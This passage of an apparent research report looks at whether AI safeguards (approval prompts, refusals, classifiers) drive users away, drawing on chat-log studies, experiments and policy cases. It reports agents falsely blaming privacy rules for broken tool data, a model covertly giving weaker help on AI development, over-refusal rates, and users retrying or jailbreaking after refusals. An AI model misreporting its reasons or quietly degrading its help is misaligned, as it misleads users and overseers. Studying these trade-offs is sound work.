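Projects seem to accept many agent-written changes with little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only about 16% had a recorded review by a person, though maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45% of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had examined, compared with 68% of those that only people had examined. This is a correlation, and people may choose to review changes they already expect to accept.

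### Do prompts make people leave?

None of these sources reports how many people stop using an agent because of its prompts. Anthropic's figures cover prompts, sessions and active users, so they don't count people who have stopped using the agent. The comparison of new and experienced users has the same gap, because someone who quits after 20 sessions never becomes an experienced user.

Anthropic's customer stories suggest that programmers annoyed by approval prompts switch them off and keep the agent. At Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, "hated babysitting approval prompts", according to Vorwerck, yet Claude Code had become the company's most popular coding agent by March 2026, when the first preview of auto mode appeared. A vendor is unlikely to publish the story of a customer who left, but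 the pattern makes sense because users who can remove the prompts with one setting have little reason to give up the whole tool over them.

Users are more likely to abandon an agent if their employer forbids bypassing its approval prompts, as Nuro did because of security and legal concerns. An engineer there who hated the prompts had to tolerate them, get around the rule or use something else. Retention figures from companies with and without such a rule would help test this, although companies that forbid bypassing probably differ in other ways too.

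Anthropic could get a better answer from its own records. People who first opened Claude Code in early August 2026 saw approval prompts on their first day, while most who started on an individual plan after 14 August did not. If prompts drive new users away, a smaller share of the later group should have quit within a week. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the automated check a week before the switch. It also would not cover programmers who put up with the prompts for months before leaving.

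## Refusals and whether users leave

Programmers can switch off an agent's approval prompts, but chatbot users can rarely switch off refusals. They can rephrase the request, accept the refusal or leave. In about half of the cases that a researcher could measure precisely in public chatbot logs, a refusal made users more likely to end the conversation. Almost no studies have followed refused users long enough to see whether they give up the product.

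AI systems refuse for different reasons, and people may react differently to each. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to hack a computer because the answer could cause harm. This is a safety refusal, and someone told that their request is inappropriate may feel accused. A chatbot may also refuse to give today's gold price because it has no live data, which gives the user little reason to argue. An image-reading tool may refuse to judge a blurred photograph, in which case the user can take another one.

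### When the same prompt gets two different responses

The strongest causal evidence comes from *RAW*, in which Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics uses the randomness in a model's output as a natural experiment. The method has five steps:

1. A language model labels the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not, whatever the reason for refusing.
2. Software turns the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and adds a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev keeps only messages that score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.
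3. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not.
4. A statistical model predicts the chance, m, that the user would have continued if the chatbot had answered.
5. Another model estimates the chance, e, that the chatbot would refuse such a message. Answered conversations with a high e resemble the refused ones, so they count for more in checking the predictions from step 4.

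With N refused conversations, the effect of a refusal is

(1/N) × [sum of (Y − m) over refused conversations − sum of (Y − m) × e/(1 − e) over answered ones].

For example, ten conversations in one log open with the same request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote the story once. One refused user left. The predicted chance that this user would have continued after an answer was 29%, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the sum. The user who got the story also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This suggests that the predictions for such requests are too high, and the conversation adds about +0.37 to the sum. The estimate for this log combines 36,410 conversations.

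Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appear with more than one group of users, so there were 19 cases, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
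| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
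| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven cases, a refusal cut the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. When the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered, users continued in roughly 36% to 41% of conversations. If refused users would otherwise have continued at the same rate, a 13-point loss means about a third fewer of them did.

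The other six cases show no distinguishable effect, but some are more reassuring than others. GPT-4.1 mini's interval rules out a loss of more than about one point, while GPT-4o mini's interval for risky conversations includes losses of up to 11 points.

Koala's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely when Kireyev compared similar requests. People who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations anyway.

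The table is a poor ranking of models because the users differ too. The same version of GPT-4o appears twice, and its loss after a refusal was 7.6 points with general users but 2.9 with the risky prompts. The apparent decrease in loss over the three GPT-4 releases could be chance, because their confidence intervals overlap so much.

### What refused users do next

Refused users seemed noticeably more likely to continue only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those users were hardly satisfied. Of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used jailbreak tactics (tricks meant to make a model drop its rules), compared with 5% of messages after an answer.

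Another 41% of their messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message takes one click and makes the chatbot respond again. In the conversations Kireyev checked, the chatbot often then produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent gain fell from 8.2 points to 1.9, with an interval that includes zero. A group of persistent users therefore explains most of the gain.

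Retrying was common in all 13 cases. Overall, users retried the request in 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and used jailbreak tactics in another 20%. Kireyev concludes that the estimates understate how much a refusal reduces satisfied use, since many of the users who stayed were still trying to get past the refusal.

But counting ended conversations can also overstate how many users leave. Some users open a new conversation and paste in the same prompt. One person in the GPT-3.5 log submitted the same jailbreak twice in a month, ending the conversation when the model refused and continuing when it answered. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo log, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once, so many people who ended a conversation evidently kept using the chatbot.

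The method has other limits. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, so the models are old. Both collections come from free research services, whose users include many enthusiasts and testers with no subscription to cancel. A hidden difference between prompts, such as a jailbreak phrase that the 1,024 numbers don't capture, could affect both the refusal and the user's decision. In six of the 13 cases, such a difference would have to triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but in the others a weaker one might be enough.

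Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat from the main results because it refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few similar prompts with answers to compare. If very frequent refusals drive the most people away, the main results would miss that effect.

### Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance

*RAW* puts all refusals under one label. Pasch (2025) separates them in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using votes from Chatbot Arena. On this website, people send a prompt, see responses from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, used them to train a classifier that was right 88% of the time, and applied it to 49,938 pairs of responses.

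| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with a safety disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a disclaimer about ability | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

People liked safety refusals least, and the gap remained after Pasch adjusted for the models and the length and relevance of their responses. Pasch suggests that a safety refusal can feel like a judgement of the user, whereas "I have no live data" sounds like an ordinary limitation.

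A less personal explanation is that the votes may depend on what the other model answered. When one model can't look up the gold price, the other usually can't either, so its answer may be a guess. When one model refuses a risky request and the other complies, the second has given the user what they wanted. The votes are correlational, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Showing the two responses side by side probably also makes refusals look worse than they would in daily use, where users don't see another model answer the same request.

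Safety refusals did somewhat better on clearly risky requests, winning 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew safety refusals, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were presumably unwarranted, although the tool will have missed some harmful prompts.

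In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested refusals for lack of knowledge in an experiment with 599 Americans. Each participant read 18 questions with prepared responses. Zero, two or four of the responses were refusals, depending on the group, and half of the rest were deliberately wrong. On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at about 1.2 for an unexplained refusal, about 3 for a wrong answer, and about three quarters of a point higher than that for a correct one.

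The researchers stress that people preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate. But participants' average accuracy ratings work out at about 3.1 out of 5 for wrong answers and 3.9 for correct ones, so they seem to have found many wrong answers fairly plausible. They might have preferred a refusal to an answer they knew was false.

Individual refusals annoyed participants, but their overall ratings of the system, which covered trust, usefulness and intention to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.4 points higher. These results are mildly encouraging for designers, but the participants had not chosen the questions and did not need the answers, and people who need an answer for urgent work may be less forgiving.

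Participants also rated the refusing systems' answers as no more accurate than the other systems' answers. They were right, because the experiment replaced equal numbers of correct and wrong answers with refusals. A system that refused four times was still wrong in half of the answers it gave. A real system that refuses mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time, but this experiment couldn't test that.

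Users can't always tell why a system refused, because an AI agent sometimes gives a false reason. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Aarushi Singh (2026) gave four older models simulated tools that looked up business records but returned empty or broken data. With a neutral instruction, the models never blamed a privacy or policy rule in 396 responses. After Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy and confidential information, they blamed a nonexistent rule in 15 of 380 responses (3.95%), nine of which concerned medical records.

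If a broken database connection leads such an agent to tell a nurse that privacy rules forbid sharing a patient's allergies, the nurse may stop using it for patient records, and the hospital may blame overly strict safeguards. The models more often treated the broken data as a real result, for example by reporting that no profile existed. They did this in 57% of responses to the neutral instruction. That error involves no refusal to prompt a complaint, and it could be much more dangerous for a patient with an allergy.

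### Partial answers and better explanations

A system can also give part of an answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play users with harmless or harmful motives and rate eight prepared responses each. Some responses answered in full, and others refused flatly, refused with a reason, or offered related information. A fifth type, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information without usable detail.

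Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been given. Partial answers came second, and they lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Yet the nine models the researchers tested seldom gave partial answers, and the reward models that score responses during training often ranked them last.

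The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and never admitted to holding anything back. That may explain some of their appeal, but it also makes them risky in professional work. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and gets a flat refusal knows to look elsewhere. If the response is instead a paragraph about how the safe dose depends on weight and age, the nurse may think that is all there is to know. The experiment measured how people felt about a response, not whether they noticed that something was missing.

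Instead of refusing, a tool can give an incomplete answer and say that it is incomplete. In Pasch's data, answers with a safety disclaimer won 27% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while safety refusals won 4%. Models probably answer milder requests with a disclaimer and refuse the worst ones, so the true benefit of a disclaimer over a refusal is likely to be smaller than that gap.

Explaining a refusal helps less reliably. Nahar and colleagues added a short reason to some refusals, for example that the system had found conflicting information. When participants met two refusals in 18 questions, the reason raised their satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9. When they met four, satisfaction rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Even 1.9 is far below the rating for a wrong answer.

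Users seem to react less badly to longer refusals than to curt ones. In *RAW*, GPT-4 Turbo's shorter refusals reduced the rate of continued conversation by 16.6 percentage points, and its longer ones reduced it by 9.6. Pasch also found that longer safety refusals won more votes, as did those that stayed closer to the user's request. Neither result shows that making a refusal longer would help, because a model may write more when the request is less serious.

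How a chatbot refuses may matter most for people in distress. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot that suddenly ends an emotional conversation can leave a user feeling rejected and less willing to seek help again. They propose that the chatbot acknowledge the distress, explain its limits and help the user choose a next step. The argument is plausible, but it rests on counselling theory and users' accounts, and nobody has yet tested the proposal.

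### From one conversation to a month

There is much less evidence on lasting abandonment. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed three months of conversations between 1,685 users and a bank's chatbot and identified 12 ways in which a conversation could stall. According to *RAW*, about 45% of long-term abandonments in that study came after a single stall, and 90% came after three or fewer.

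The figures don't show that a single failure is often enough to lose a customer, because customers may have left for other reasons. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users meet exactly one stall and the rest meet more. If 100 users then leave for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, about 60 of them will have left after a single stall. A better test would compare the share of users who leave after a stall with the share who leave without one. The bank's chatbot was also failing to make progress, which is closer to a lack of ability than to a safety refusal, and customers who gave up on it could presumably still phone the bank.

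The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from Chai, a company whose app lets people chat with AI companions. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to five chatbots and counted how many returned after 30 days. Chai reported the figures itself.

| Chatbot | Safety score of its responses | 30-day retention compared with the baseline |
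|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Baseline with further training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer version, then trained on users' safe edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer version, then trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The researchers conclude that moderation can improve retention. The first three rows seem to support this, but each safer chatbot had also had more training, which could have made it more enjoyable to talk to for reasons other than safety.

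Two comparisons come closer to isolating safety's effect on retention, but their results conflict. Adding the moderation layer to the least safe chatbot raised retention by about 5% (from 127.6% of the baseline to 134.5%). Training on safe edits instead of all edits lowered it by about 5% (from 127.6% to 120.6%). Both differences could be noise, because the paper gives neither group sizes nor significance tests. If each group had 1,000 people and 10% of baseline users returned, the moderation layer would have kept about seven more people, and chance would often produce a bigger gap.

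The test also provides little evidence about refusals. The paper describes the moderation layer as rejecting unsafe responses but doesn't describe what users saw when it did. If the app replaced an unsafe message with a better one, nobody would have felt refused. The result is still evidence against the idea that safer behaviour always drives users away, at least among people looking for companionship. A companion that suddenly turns abusive is unpleasant as well as unsafe, so many of its users may want the filter.

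### Photographs that the software would not read

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's system to look for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected poor photographs, and these rejections took up the nurses' time. According to the MIT Technology Review article on the project, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work.

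The nurses' belief that some rejected images showed healthy eyes is not strong evidence that the rejections were unnecessary, because Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess these photographs. A system that guessed from a dark image could miss disease that threatens sight.

Rejecting poor photographs protected patients from a bad guess, but it could also mean a trip for them, whereas under the old routine they could wait at home for the specialist's reading. Sending the rejected images to the remote specialist would have kept the quality check and spared some patients the trip, although the specialist would have found some of the images unreadable too.

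*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial of a deep-learning system in Thailand's national screening programme. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, the programme referred 2,412 (31.5%) because of eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. That total doesn't show how many people had to travel only because their images were unreadable.

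When a tool refuses poor input, the user at least learns what to fix. A nurse can dim the lights and try again, whereas someone refused on safety grounds can usually only reword the request. That advantage disappears when the user can't fix the problem, as in a clinic with no room dark enough for good photographs.

### Refusals in professional work

Doctors and security engineers have good reasons to ask questions that look dangerous. An engineer checking whether a software flaw is serious may need the same code as someone planning to exploit it. But the experiments on refusals recruited members of the public, and the chatbot logs don't record anyone's occupation, so neither shows how professionals react when a tool refuses a legitimate request.

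Over-refusal rates can be high on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Nahar and colleagues cite one in which a Llama 3.1 model refused 57% of the factual questions it should have answered, and another in which Qwen2-VL fully refused 23% of harmless prompts. Both models are old, and benchmark designers often choose prompts likely to cause trouble, so a hospital or security team should not expect these rates in daily use.

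Even a low rate of over-refusal is noticeable to someone who uses a tool all day. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of an engineer's requests, and the engineer makes 50 a day, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one over-refusal each day. A chatbot user who makes one request a day would see one every 50 days on average. Professionals could also be the most likely to retry, because the work still has to be done, and the most likely to switch, because they may know of another tool that will do it.

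Instead of refusing, a provider can pass a risky request to a weaker model that is less able to help with serious harm. The user still gets an answer and can keep working. No published study seems to have measured whether this keeps more users than refusing does. People's preference for wrong answers over refusals suggests that they would like this approach better, but also that their ratings would be a poor guide to whether the weaker model's answers were good enough. For example, a security engineer might accept a flawed patch from the weaker model without realising that the stronger one would have found the mistake.

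Telling users about the switch would let them check the answer more carefully or use another tool, though it might annoy those who are paying for the stronger model. A provider could measure these effects from its logs if it switches models whenever a request's risk score passes a fixed threshold. Requests just below the threshold are nearly the same as those just above it, so a sharp difference between the two groups in how many users return the following month would probably be due to the switch.

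## How user departures favour safer or riskier designs

Users who leave over a safeguard can change the tool for everyone who stays. Developers track usage and complaints, and hospitals and companies consider both before renewing a contract. If too many people leave, the next version may have fewer warnings or refusals. Fewer people then leave, which reduces the pressure to loosen the tool further. Feedback can also make designs stricter. If a loosened tool injures a patient, the hospital complains, the developer adds a hard stop, and some doctors start avoiding the tool again.

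Complaints about friction probably influence design more than evidence of harm does, because they arrive sooner. A nurse knows within a minute that a warning was pointless, while a wrong dose may show up days later as an unexplained bleed, or never.

If the least patient users leave first, complaints fall, and the developer may conclude that people have accepted the friction. A developer that listens only to current users could keep adding checks to a tool that fewer and fewer people use.

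### A readmission score at Duke

No published study seems to have traced this whole loop, but researchers at Duke University have studied part of it. In November 2017 Duke's main hospital introduced a score from Epic that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned readmission after discharge. A red alert marks high-risk patients so staff can plan their discharge more carefully. The hospital had a financial reason to try the score, since the US government pays hospitals less if too many patients are readmitted, but use later declined.

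To find out why, Sperber, Haas and colleagues held three workshops with five to ten clinicians each (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, 2026). Together they drew a diagram of what had encouraged or discouraged use, which the researchers then turned into a simulation.

The diagram has a balancing loop, in which success weakens the pressure that produced it. The penalty makes managers interested in the score, so they train staff to use it. Readmissions fall, the penalty shrinks, and managers lose interest. The diagram also has reinforcing loops, in which staff who see the score helping patients use it more. Those loops were weak at Duke. Readmission is fairly rare, and the team that discharged a patient often doesn't treat them when they return, so staff seldom saw the score's effect. Some case managers had also learned what triggered the red alert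 and no longer needed it, much like the German GPs who stopped needing their prescribing program.

In the simulation, quick training and low staff turnover cut readmissions rapidly, but interest faded as the rate approached the government's target. When the researchers gave other priorities five times the weight, interest faded sooner and fewer people received training. When they instead lowered the number of avoided readmissions staff needed to see before believing in the score, from 100 a month to 3.5, staff stayed interested after managers had stopped caring, and readmissions fell below the target.

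The researchers wrote the equations behind these results to match the workshops. The results show that the clinicians' explanation is consistent but don't establish that it is true, and they concern only one tool at one hospital.

The model doesn't include safety friction or a developer who changes the tool, but its weak reinforcing loop is likely to be a problem for safeguards generally. For example, a doctor remembers waiting for the pharmacist after a hard stop, but nobody sees the overdose it prevented.

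### How many departures cancel the benefit?

A simple rule gives the point at which departures outweigh a safeguard's protection. Suppose a tool causes S harms per 1,000 tasks with the safeguard and P without it, where S is smaller than P. The fallback option causes F. If a share *a* of the tasks moves to the fallback because of the safeguard, total harm per 1,000 tasks is

(1 − a)S + aF.

The safeguard lowers total harm only when this is less than P. If F exceeds P, that means

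a < (P − S)/(F − S).

With S = 1, P = 3 and F = 5, the limit is 50%. The safeguard prevents two harms for every 1,000 tasks that stay and adds two for every 1,000 that leave, so it breaks even when half the tasks leave. With F = 21, the limit is 10%, because every 1,000 tasks that leave add 18 harms, and preventing that many takes 9,000 tasks that stay.

If F is no greater than P, departures can reduce the gain but can't eliminate it as long as some tasks stay with the tool. With F = 2, total harm would fall from 3 to 2 even if everyone left.

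Workarounds lower the limit. Suppose people still use the tool but bypass the safeguard on a share *w* of all tasks, and those tasks cause harm at the old rate P. The limit becomes (1 − w)(P − S)/(F − S), so if *w* is half, the first limit drops from 50% to 25%.

Nobody has measured all of these quantities for a real clinical or workplace AI tool. The share *a* is especially hard to measure because it excludes people who would have left anyway. Averages can also mislead, because if people mostly take their riskiest tasks elsewhere, F may be much higher for those tasks than for the tool's ordinary work.

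The rule counts only harm, so it omits the benefits people lose when they abandon a tool. A doctor who gives up a diagnostic tool and sends every patient to a specialist may cause no extra injuries but make everyone wait longer. The rule also doesn't account for who suffers the harm. Users feel the friction, but many of the injuries happen to patients or strangers, so anyone who fills in S, P and F from users' experience will leave those people out.

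Deliberate misusers should be counted separately because a safeguard may be meant to drive them away. If a chatbot refuses to help someone build a weapon and that person has to use a weaker model instead, F is lower than P for that person, even if F is higher than P for a nurse with a harmless question. A single departure rate for both groups would count the misuser's departure against the safeguard, although it shows that the safeguard worked.

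### The seat-belt interlock

From August 1973, the US government required new cars without automatic protection, such as air bags, to have an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Drivers had defeated an earlier buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them, so the interlock checked that they sat down before buckling.

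The interlock worked well at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a 19-city survey that found belt use of about 67% in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in the previous year's cars, which had only the buzzer. Another survey found 59% and 28%. Part of the rise may have come from better belts, since regulators also began requiring one-piece lap and shoulder belts in 1973.

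But many drivers disconnected the interlock, and belt use fell again. In some cars they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The system could also mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger and prevent the car from starting.

Regulators had some warning of this from an earlier study of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and 23% of trips with no reminder, but a third said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. People are less likely to tamper with a rental car, so the study overstated how well the interlock would last. If participants in a short trial of an AI tool can't switch off its safeguards, the trial could likewise overstate how well those safeguards would last.

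In October 1974, after many complaints, Congress barred regulators from requiring seat-belt interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The replacement was a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tested it in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

Under the break-even rule, the interlock could never have become harmful because drivers disconnected it, since a driver who did so was about as safe as one who had never had it (F was roughly equal to P). The rule fails here because it treats the design as fixed, when in fact the drivers who objected also ended the requirement for those who would have tolerated it.

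The ban stayed in force long after the interlock was gone. When a petitioner asked regulators in 1998 to require a more effective seat-belt reminder, they replied that they had no authority to require a sound longer than eight seconds. Ford then voluntarily added a reminder that chimed on and off for up to five minutes, starting with some of its 2000 models. One unpopular hard stop had therefore kept regulators from requiring much milder designs for more than two decades.

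### Loosening refusals after complaints

AI developers can change a safeguard much faster than Congress can. OpenAI says it received feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. It says the next version, GPT-5.3 Instant, significantly reduces unnecessary refusals. Anthropic also changed the approval default in Claude Code after evidence that users were bypassing the approval prompts.

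The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, passed anything it flagged to a less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

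In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. This cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

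Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is the closest thing to evidence that departures helped loosen the safeguards. But Perla's company benefits when customers spread their work over several models, and users who want to rely less on Claude have not necessarily left it. Anthropic had also said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time, so complaints may have affected how fast it loosened them more than whether it did.

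The looser classifier is not necessarily riskier. Anthropic says the classifier now distinguishes better between harmless and dangerous questions, and requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150, an 85% reduction. If the 150 include all five dangerous requests, users gain a lot and the public loses no protection, but if two of the five get through, the new classifier misses 40% of the dangerous requests the old one blocked. We can't tell which happened from the 85% reduction alone.

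Complaints can also lead a company to make a safeguard more visible without removing it. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing leading AI models, without telling the user. After what Willison (2026) calls a "huge outcry", the company apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. Affected users who know about the safeguard can take their work elsewhere, so disclosure may increase departures, but it also keeps people from relying on a deliberately weakened answer.

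Not every change to Fable 5 has made it less restrictive. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that when the model returned to users around the start of July, it had a new classifier that might cause more false positives.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The US Department of Defense left Anthropic over limits the company refused to loosen. The department had used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a data system run by the software company Palantir. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department insisted on access for "all lawful purposes".

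When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which went much further than choosing another supplier. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon was still free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

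In September a different court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

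The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A Korean account of the same report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), adds that the department missed its end-of-August deadline because so many systems contained Claude. Google, xAI and OpenAI took over the work.

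Both sides agree that the usage limits caused the split, so the customer's reason for leaving is unusually clear. It is less clear whether the limits prevented any harm. If the new suppliers allow the uses that Anthropic ruled out, and their models make as many mistakes, F equals P and the limits only changed who supplied the software. If their contracts or models are stricter than Anthropic's critics wanted, some protection may remain. The people most at risk from surveillance or a faulty weapon had no part in the decision.

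The departure did not loosen Anthropic's limits, but it may weaken the bargaining position of the next supplier that wants limits of its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. A customer with several models already installed can drop one in much less than six months.

### Liability, insurance and professional duty

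Lawsuits encourage safer designs by making someone other than the victim pay for harm. Suppose a developer earns $1,000 per 1,000 tasks, and a safeguard reduces usage by 20%. With S = 1 and P = 3, the developer's tool causes 0.8 harms with the safeguard and 3 without it. The safeguard reduces revenue by $200 and avoids 2.2 harms, so keeping it is profitable if each harm would cost the developer more than about $91, but a developer that never pays for harm would drop it.

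But the developer doesn't pay for injuries under the fallback option, so a developer facing liability will keep the safeguard even if F is 21 and the safeguard raises total harm from 3 to 5 per 1,000 tasks. Liability can also encourage too many warnings, because an injured patient may sue over a missing alert, while hardly anyone will sue over a large number of useless ones.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will strengthen this pressure. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was negligent.

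An insurer can charge a hospital more for switching off safeguards, or refuse to cover it, so that the hospital faces the cost before any claim arises. To set a sensible price, the insurer needs to know how often the tool causes claims, and it may have little data on a new AI tool. It might then exclude AI altogether, which would discourage hospitals from buying tools with strong safeguards as much as those with weak ones. Insurers also base premiums on claims rather than injuries, so errors that patients never discover won't affect the price.

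Doctors have further reasons to accept checks. They remain responsible for a note that an AI scribe has drafted, and a regulator can discipline them even if no patient sues. British GPs gave liability worries as one of their reasons for dropping scribes, so fear of too little protection can drive users away, as friction can. Responsibility for the note also gives doctors a reason to read each draft before signing it, but a hurried doctor can sign without reading, and the record won't show the difference.

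### Buyers and regulators

Large customers can ask for a safeguard to be changed rather than removed. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, and some customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the replacement, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The Stack reports that Anthropic's systems can still monitor the data for misuse, such as attempts to hack another company, and that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

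Customers got more control over their data, and Anthropic kept its ability to check for misuse. The new system will roll out in phases, and until it reaches them, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention. During that period, Anthropic presumably has less data for detecting misuse that unfolds over several days.

Regulators can also require checks that customers would not choose. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

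An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Developers therefore have at least another year in which customers' complaints can shape their designs before the oversight duties apply. Even then, a stop button will do little good if users are so tired of approval requests that they accept them without checking.

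Rules for users may work better than rules for the device. After the interlock failed, American states began to fine people who didn't wear seat belts. Observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992, by which time 42 states had such laws. The Transportation Research Board reports that in 2002 belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% elsewhere. States with stricter laws may have differed in other ways. Police can also see a missing seat belt far more easily than a hospital can tell that an AI note went unread.

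### Do safeguards win customers?

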